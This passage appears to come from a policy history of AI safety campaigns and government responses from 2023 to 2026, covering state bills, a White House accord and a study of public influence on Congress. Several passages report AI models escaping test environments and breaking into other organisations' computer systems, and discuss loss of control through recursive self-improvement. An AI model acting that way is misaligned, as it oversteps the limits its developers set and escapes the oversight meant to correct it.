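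Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. He was largely right, since misuse had been one of the two main subjects at Bletchley. Those who had found the institute's agenda too narrow in 2023 had the most cause to complain. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, was disappointed by the turn from safety towards national security. The AI Now Institute warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that putting commercial models into military systems would bring security risks of its own.

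Loss of control, Bletchley's other main subject, stayed within the institute's remit. In a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government cited Bengio's international report on possible risks from "the models themselves" and said the institute would be critical to understanding those risks. In July 2025 the institute helped launch a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. It now belongs to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* describes the institute's mission, in terms that would also have suited its old name, as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI".

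The American change went further. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick complained that national security had been a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. The centre would study "demonstrable risks". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as his examples, along with foreign influence through rival countries' AI, but not loss of control.

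CAISI remained part of the standards agency NIST, which described it as the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial models (NIST, 2025). MacKenzie, writing on behalf of an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed this as the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, instead saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition.

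The work that followed supports both of them. CAISI's staff kept looking for weaknesses in American companies' products, and in 2025 they found flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. That September they also published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, which they judged less capable and less secure than American ones. The methods were much the same as before, but the government now also used them to show which country was ahead. Even the concern about loss of control remained under different wording, because Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on the "control" of AI systems and on how they reach their decisions.

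### California's first attempt

The federal retreat left more of the dispute to the states, where it had begun a year earlier. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in California, where an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, usually after helping to write it. One of the bill's three sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. Nine months earlier, the center had published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, without proposing a remedy.

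Developers of the largest models would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as weapons that caused mass casualties or cyberattacks that did $500 million of damage.

Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed a letter supporting the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies and, separately, more than 100 people from Hollywood. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed it in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi did so in a separate statement.

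Anthropic's July letter, which offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it, had the clearest effect on the text. In August he dropped a proposed new regulator and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened, and he publicly credited the company's suggestions. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The scientists' and employees' letters had no comparable effect on the text, although they may have helped the bill pass the legislature.

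Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that rules based on a model's size could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill took no account of whether a system was used for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Critics of the extinction warnings had been making similar arguments, and Newsom signed 17 narrower AI bills at around the same time. But heavy pressure from companies in his own state is at least as likely a reason for the veto. He asked a group of academics to advise him on what to do next, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

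### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The technology industry had lobbied for this kind of preemption, arguing that companies could not follow 50 sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states regulating AI would risk losing federal broadband money.

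Forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, followed by 260 state legislators from all 50 states and by 17 Republican governors. More than 140 organisations, including civil rights, labour and consumer groups, had also written. Amodei called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt" in the New York Times. People who had argued in 2023 over which risks mattered now wanted the same clause removed, because it threatened laws on discrimination and deepfakes as well as any future law on catastrophic risk.

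Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, decided the outcome. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the clause, with exceptions for laws on both subjects. She withdrew her support the next day, after child-safety groups and others attacked the wording. Early on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the clause.

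The opposition was smaller than the margin suggests. Once the compromise had collapsed, Cruz could see that he would lose, and he voted with the majority, as did other senators who had backed him. Even so, this episode is some of the stronger evidence that letters influenced policy, because the text changed within weeks of them and the senator who changed it gave reasons that matched those in the letters. Those reasons concerned children and singers and had very little to do with extinction.

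### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Newsom's advisers published their final report in June 2025. They recommended more disclosure of AI companies' safety practices, protections for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting serious incidents. Wiener built these ideas into a narrower bill, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and credited the report. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's law.

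| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required, and public | Required, and public |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
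| Maximum fine | A share of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The word "frontier", which Helfrich wanted people to reject, is now in the title of a law, since SB 53's full name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law also follows the safety campaigners' definition of the problem, as it deals with catastrophic risks, including models that escape their developers' control. But it leaves out most of the remedy they wanted. Companies must publish a plan and follow it, but no outsider has to approve a model before its release, and the law falls far short of the ban on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute's signatories called for three weeks later.

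New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. More than 150 parents wrote to Governor Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged, while technology companies pressed for amendments or a veto. Hochul removed the prohibition, cut the fines and added an office to oversee the companies. About a week before she signed the bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

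## Warnings from AI company staff and government responses in 2026

On 22 October 2025, three weeks after California's governor signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. No head of a leading AI company signed.

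Better engineering could satisfy the first condition, much as improving accuracy can resolve complaints about face recognition errors. The second condition would still apply even if every scientist thought the machines were safe. This made the statement harder to answer than the institute's 2023 request for a six-month pause, but its demands were also much greater, and the US government did not take it up. In December, Trump instead moved against the states' AI laws.

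The next big appeal came from people who were building the technology, and they asked for far less.

### A request from inside the companies

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

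The signatories said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. If each generation builds the next faster than people can check it, a fault in one model's goals could pass to its successors before anyone notices.

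They turned to the government because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. It also could not tell whether a rival that had promised to slow down was doing so. Some experts compared the solution to nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits because it can check that the other is keeping to them.

This request was more specific than the 2023 extinction statement, which had proposed no remedy. But it did not commit the companies to anything, and Amodei could sign it and keep training larger models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

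Anthropic had described the problem in much the same way a month earlier. In June it published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code merged into its codebase, and that the world had no tools for deliberately pacing this acceleration if it continued. In this case, then, a company raised the issue first, although many who signed the July statement worked for its competitors.

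### What Washington was already doing

By the time the staff statement appeared, all the main parts of the US government had some AI policy under way. Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June (Federal Register, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order let officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agreed. Less than two weeks before signing it, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared the policy could weaken America's technological lead.

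On the day he signed, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives had a discussion draft of a broad AI bill ready, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Its first part dealt with the governance of frontier AI. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune said in late July that he had been working on AI legislation "for quite a while".

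Officials had also held back particular models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its models. Nolan described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. The administration was willing to slow a company down when it saw a security risk, but it decided case by case, and outsiders could not tell what standard it was applying.

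### The week of the resignation

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic, announced on X that he had quit. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of racing ahead without acting responsibly. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), he gave up his equity in Anthropic, which was preparing to go public.

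Coxon gave up more by resigning than Hinton did when he left Google in 2023, and he left more angrily. But Coxon was unknown, and he had only had four months to learn how the company makes decisions. His post carried more weight because colleagues who had not resigned backed it up. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Another researcher there, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction could happen in the next few years.

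"Could" covers a wide range of probabilities. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported that Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but considered current models low-risk. Anthropic's draft investor prospectus, which leaked later that month, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list even unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the prospectus is weaker evidence of what the staff believed than Hubinger's reply.

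On Wednesday Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session of Congress on AI. OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. The same day a coalition wrote to Trump about his June order. The letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thanked the administration for its efforts but said its framework for reviewing frontier models "must be public" (ARI, 2026). Coalitions usually need more than a day to agree on a letter, so work on this one probably began before Coxon posted.

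Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that the latest warnings from AI company staff had drawn a broader reaction than earlier ones, including from lawmakers who seldom joined these debates. Democrats led the calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. Ted Cruz, who had tried to override state AI laws a year earlier, said on television that he was working with Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about "catastrophic risks".

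By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Coxon's warning included no bill, so many of them turned to ideas they already had, which closely fits Kingdon's description of advocates lying in wait with their solutions. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his existing bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, which Lieu had already suggested privately to his party's leaders. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

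A senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that such extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of the people who made them. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly so that other committees' staff would not have to learn the subject. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wanted rules but said "we need AI to flourish".

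The House Republican leaders, who controlled what came to a vote, showed no sign of hurry. The only related measure Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring to the floor the following week was a narrow bill on data centres. The House had four working days left before the November election, so Coxon's resignation came at about the worst time of the year for getting a law passed. By contrast, the ACLU had published its 2019 test of face recognition on California legislators just before they voted on a bill.

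### The duty-of-care draft

The Cruz-Klobuchar talks predate Coxon's post, since Thune was already describing long-running work on the legislation in late July. The post may have sped up the talks. Two days after it, Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. But a day later, Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go.

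Details of the Senate bill came out on Monday 14 September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, listed three main elements: a "duty of care" for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and preemption of state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

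A duty of care is an old idea in negligence law. A builder who digs a trench across a pavement has to fence it, and if somebody falls in, a court decides whether the fence was good enough. Under the Senate draft, a company whose model was good at finding software flaws might have to show how it had tested the model and what it had done to stop criminals from using it. The law would not need to list every precaution in advance, which suits a technology that changes quickly, but nobody would know exactly what counted as reasonable until officials or courts had decided some cases.

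California's SB 1047, sponsored by the Center for AI Safety, had contained a similar duty of reasonable care in 2024, before the governor vetoed it. The Senate draft's main remedy therefore came from that bill and was at least two years older than Coxon's post. Unlike SB 1047, the Senate draft would preempt state AI laws. Senators had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a clause against such laws, but the new draft revived the idea and added a federal standard to replace them. That could appeal to companies facing different rules in each state. Gold and Wu (2026) noted in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks.

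The draft also had competitors. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) identified Trump's continued opposition to regulation as a bigger obstacle. On 16 September, eight days after the resignation, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the election as "essentially shut".

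One news report had called Cruz and Klobuchar co-sponsors, but they had not agreed on a text. On 29 September both told the news site Semafor that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Cruz said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Any committee vote would have to wait until the few weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress in January.

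In Signé's terms, Coxon and his colleagues helped open the agenda window very wide, but the decision window stayed closed. They made the talks more prominent and perhaps faster for a few days. There is no sign that they changed the draft's contents.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders and Casar introduced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. According to *Reason* magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. It would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

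Sanders's bill is closer to the Future of Life Institute's position, in both language and remedy, than any other US bill so far. It is less clear whether Coxon's resignation prompted it. Sanders announced the bill within three days of the resignation, but a bill that creates a government department would normally take much longer to prepare. In December 2025 he had also called for a halt to building new data centres. The resignation gave him a good moment to announce the bill, but he would probably have introduced something like it anyway.

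The list of precursor traits is the bill's most contested feature. Without one, a ban would take effect only after somebody had built a superintelligence, which would be too late if nobody could control it. But a list broad enough to stop companies early may also cover products that people already use, which is the objection in *Reason*'s headline. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had faced a similar problem when they proposed to review any component that might lead to a forbidden robot.

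### What the companies signed on 29 September

A few hours after Semafor reported that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

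1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. These should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from getting into outside computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
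4. A committee of independent directors who receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but for now it creates no legal requirements. Trump said it was "almost like a constitution" and called it "morally binding", a phrase CBS News quoted in its headline, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The comparison to a constitution is odd because nobody can enforce the accord, though the signatories do face some pressure to keep a promise they made beside the president.

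The third layer, outside audits, has a longer history than the rest. The 2023 pause letter called for outside experts to audit and oversee safety rules shared by all the labs, and SB 1047 would have required an outside audit every year. California and New York then left audits out of the laws they passed in 2025. Audits returned in a White House document, in a much weaker form. Under the accord, auditors check each company's own controls and report to its directors, who decide what to do.

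| Who asked | Main request | What the accord offers |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff, 28 July | US support for international tools to slow development if necessary | Regular meetings among the companies, with no plan for slowing down |
| The coalition, 9 September | Publication of the framework for the government's reviews of new models | A published accord on the companies' own controls, which is a separate matter |
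| OpenAI, 9 September | Mandatory national safety requirements | Voluntary controls and a mention of possible laws |
| Senate draft, mid-September | Proof of reasonable precautions, and a federal power to block models | Proof for outside auditors and directors, with no power for the government |
| Sanders and Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI | No limit on what companies may build |

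Three weeks earlier, one of the signatories had publicly requested more than the government offered. The usual picture of companies resisting rules that a government wants to impose therefore does not describe September 2026 very well, although the request may have been self-interested. A company risks little by asking for regulation when Congress is unlikely to pass any, and OpenAI favoured a bill that would also have removed state laws.

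Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu (2026) reported both reactions in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and described the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures.

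That run of failures probably explains the content of the accord better than any letter or resignation does. The clause about models getting into outside systems followed disclosures of such incidents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coxon had warned of extinction, which none of the accord's reported terms mentions. His post is more likely to have influenced the date. Two pages of voluntary commitments can be written in three weeks, and the White House had good reason to want a visible response after a month in which both parties had demanded action. But the incidents had already created the same pressure, and no official is known to have credited him.

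### The case against slowing down

The White House mostly emphasized what the country stood to lose. At the unveiling of a new government website on the 29th, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expected to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This position reflected an older worry that a country that slowed down would let China take the lead.

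The worry about China is a serious argument against slowing down alone. If American companies stopped for a year and Chinese ones did not, the most capable models might soon come from developers outside Washington's authority. The staff statement was written with this objection in mind, so it called for international tools that would let each side verify the other's slowdown. The worry is a much weaker argument against building these tools, because a country can develop them without agreeing to slow down.

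A news report that day also raised doubts about self-regulation. Basu noted that, during OpenAI's annual conference, The New York Times reported that the company's leaders had dismissed safety concerns raised by insiders months before OpenAI models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Under the accord, staff with similar warnings could take them to an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Whether this helps depends on the directors, who may want the next model released as much as the executives do.

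More staff left after the accord. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Following this advice would weaken the campaign, because a statement like "Pacing the Frontier" gets its authority from people inside the companies, and if all the worried staff leave, none will be left to sign the next one. Hubinger's confirmation, for example, mattered because he still worked at Anthropic.

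### How "super intelligence" became the official name for AI

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". According to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, this applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations and contracts.

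The order defines super intelligence with an existing statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. The definition does not require unusual capability, so it can include a spam filter on a federal inbox.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order came about a week after Trump proposed the name at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. After the speech, he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", with no option to keep "artificial intelligence". "Super intelligence" won with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes.

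Campaigners had spent more than a decade using almost the same word, "superintelligence", as a warning. The Future of Life Institute used it for what it wanted to ban, as did Sanders and Casar in the title of their bill. But AI companies used the word too. Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, named his new company Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs a year later. Investors and engineers already associated the word with something promising, and Trump's use of it is much closer to theirs. He gave his own reason for the change, and there is no evidence that he meant to deprive his critics of the word.

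It may still have that effect. Campaigners who ask Congress to ban superintelligence mean a machine that does not exist yet, but officials who follow the order use the same word for every AI system the government owns. Someone who learned the term from a federal website might think the proposed ban covers all of those systems. As Entman pointed out about "affirmative action," people who use a widely accepted term in a different sense risk being misunderstood. As with the AI ethics advocates Schiff studied, the campaigners' language entered federal documents without their definition of the problem, and in this case with nearly the opposite meaning.

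How long the new name lasts will depend partly on Congress. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition and say whether existing laws should change to match it. Only Congress can change the statutes, so for now an agency's letter to a company may use "SI" while citing a law that uses "AI".

Some parts of the government took up the term quickly. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Voice of America, the state-funded broadcaster, was using "SI" in headlines by November. But Newsweek reported on 6 December that agencies were using the new name unevenly. An order can change the wording of official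 documents faster than it can change how officials speak, and a later president could quickly reverse it.

### Congress in December and a British proposal

The ban on superintelligence had not become law by early December. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. Sanders continued to call for the full ban. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) covered a Senate speech in which he again called for a pause.

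Casar's narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement, addresses the danger that "Pacing the Frontier" singled out in July. He agreed with the staff about the problem more than the remedy, since they wanted tools to slow recursive self-improvement and he wanted to forbid it. A ban would also avoid the confusion over the word "superintelligence", but it would be difficult to draft. AI already writes much of the code at the leading companies, so lawmakers would have to decide how much human direction is enough. Diplomats have failed to settle that question for weapons since 2014.

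On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham also warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improved itself without human direction, and he called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. His office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

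The wording is the best evidence of a link to campaigning. The staff statement repeated a fear of self-improving AI that Anthropic's research had raised weeks earlier, and by November politicians in two countries were repeating it too. Campaigners had also asked for something like the compact in September 2025, when more than 200 prominent people, including Hinton and Bengio, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Burnham's "line in the sand" sounds similar, but the phrase is common, and officials could have learned about self-improving AI directly from the companies or from the government's AI Security Institute.

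The timing suggests other causes for the plan. Britain's G20 presidency was set well before any of the year's warnings, and an incoming chair needs a theme. The American and Chinese leaders had also just discussed human control of AI in Shenzhen. In September, a British parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill, which put more direct pressure on ministers than a resignation in San Francisco did. Without an earlier version of the plan to compare, nobody can tell whether the staff warnings changed it or only made it easier to explain.

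According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. He did not promise the committee its bill. Rishi Sunak had chosen much the same order three years earlier, when he hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park and declined to rush into legislation at home.

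## Measuring whether campaigns lead governments

Most of the campaigns described so far are well known partly because a government acted soon after them, so they are a poor sample for judging how often campaigns work. When officials ignore a letter, journalists soon lose interest in it, and later writers on AI policy have little reason to look it up.

Coincidence can also make a campaign look successful. Suppose a government makes six announcements about AI a year, on dates unrelated to any campaign. A letter published on a random day would have about a 63 percent chance of being followed by an announcement within 60 days. The chance is lower if the announcement has to address the same problem, but many letters and speeches about AI are so broad that an observer can usually find some overlap.

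Campaigners also choose when to publish. When they time a release to a pending decision, as the ACLU did with its test on California's legislators, the gap between the two will be short whether or not the release influenced the decision. The three tests of triggering help with a single case, but they can't show how often campaigns succeed.

### Letters without a response

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Thousands of people signed it, and Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, but no government is known to have acted on the letter in the following months. Many of the same people signed the institute's July letter on autonomous weapons, yet few accounts of AI policy cover the January letter in detail.

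In 2025 a coalition of consumer, labour, environmental and other groups launched a "People's AI Action Plan" to counter the Trump administration's plan (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*). There is no sign that the administration changed course because of it. The US government also didn't take up a call that October to ban superintelligence.

Other letters are harder to classify. In 2026 the European consumer organisation BEUC published a joint letter about preserving the "scope and integrity" of the EU's AI Act. The EU amended the act in July and delayed its rules on high-risk systems by sixteen months. The letter may have saved some clauses, but only a comparison of drafts could show that. A year earlier, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in applying the act. The delay partly met that request, but officials had been discussing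 one before the companies wrote, because the technical standards were running late.

The result also depends on how long one waits for a government to respond. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff voice safety concerns without retaliation. Fifteen months later, California gave some of these staff legal protection. An observer who allowed one year for a response would call the letter a failure, but might call it a success after two.

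Picking a few failures by hand is no more reliable than picking a few successes. A fair count would require listing every letter on the day it appeared, recording its demands, and checking each outcome after the same interval. Nobody seems to have done this for AI.

### Who leads whom on Twitter

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) counted messages of all kinds from 2017 to 2019 instead of choosing cases. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

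Schiff sorted the tweets into three frames by keyword. "Growth" and "productivity" signalled innovation, "bias" and "privacy" signalled ethics, and "China" and "arms race" signalled competition between countries. One tweet could count towards several frames. To check the results, he classified 1,000 public and 1,000 congressional tweets by hand. Tweets flagged by the keywords usually did fit the frame, but the keywords missed 30 percent of the public's tweets about ethics. The competition list also included "weapon" and "lethal", so a tweet opposing killer robots could be counted as worry about losing an arms race.

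At the start of 2017, hardly any of the AI tweets by members of Congress mentioned ethics. By the end of 2019, about half did. Among the public's AI tweets, the share rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent.

Schiff first checked whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did, after allowing for trends over time. The table shows how much more Congress tweeted when public tweeting was one standard deviation (roughly one typical swing) above normal. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least that strong if no real link existed. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

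| Subject of the tweets | Increase in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 3.7% | 0.733 |

His second method, vector autoregression, tests whether one series of numbers helps to predict another. It predicts each group's tweets or articles from what all three groups published in earlier weeks. With two weeks of history, the equation for Congress looks like this:

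C(t) = a + b₁C(t−1) + b₂C(t−2) + p₁P(t−1) + p₂P(t−2) + n₁N(t−1) + n₂N(t−2) + error

C, P and N stand for the week-to-week changes in output from Congress, the public and the New York Times, and t is the current week. The values of a, b, p and n are those that best fit the three years of data. If p₁ and p₂ are close to zero, the public's earlier tweets add little to a forecast based on Congress's own earlier output and the newspaper's coverage. If they are clearly above zero, the public "leads" Congress in the statistical sense. Matching equations for the public and the newspaper mean the method can also detect influence in the other direction.

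Schiff found that the public led Congress on AI in general and on innovation, but not on ethics or competition. Public tweeting accounted for 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress had no comparable effect on the public. He had thought ordinary people might have special influence on ethics, since faulty systems harm them, but he found no evidence of it.

Public attention to an issue can predict what politicians say later without causing it. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a company is selling face recognition to the police. People tweet about it that evening, and a senator's office puts out a statement the following week. The tweets would come before the statement even if the senator never saw them, because both were reactions to the news story. Schiff included the New York Times partly to allow for public mood, but his models leave out elections and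 focusing events, and he warns against reading the results as proof of cause.

There is also some doubt about whether the public tweeted before Congress did. When Schiff used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier in the first kind of model, the effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Most of the link is therefore between tweets in the same week, and weekly totals can't show who tweeted first within a week.

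Schiff points out that a busy week of AI tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4 percent more from the public, compared with 22.4 percent more from Congress when the public was busy. But Congress sent about seven AI tweets in a normal week and the public sent about 31,000, so a couple of extra tweets was a large percentage increase only for Congress. The p-values for the two directions were almost the same.

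The result on ethics is weaker than it sounds. The published p-values imply that the true link for ethics could plausibly be anywhere from a 5 percent fall to a 31 percent rise, and the link for innovation anywhere from a 4 percent rise to a 36 percent rise. These ranges overlap so much that the public may have influenced both about equally. The keywords also missed some ethics tweets, which would tend to hide a real link.

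The study's biggest limitation for judging campaigns is that "the public" means people who used the hashtag #AI. These users were probably younger, more urban and more often male than the population, and Schiff distinguishes them from the academics and civil society groups who specialise in AI ethics. Congress's interest in ethics grew enormously with little influence from these users, so something else must have driven it, possibly campaigners talking directly to members and their staff, but the study didn't measure such contacts.

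Work on other subjects also suggests that legislators' responses depend on who is speaking. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state legislators respond to both local constituents and national politicians, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans in their own states.

Counting messages has become a less reliable way to measure public concern. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes an experiment in which state legislators received emails written by people and by GPT-3, an early language model. On gun control and health, they replied to both kinds about equally often. On policing, reproductive rights and taxes, they replied less often to GPT-3's emails. Current models write far better than GPT-3, so a surge of letters to a legislature may now come from very few people.

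### Emails to 7,300 legislative offices

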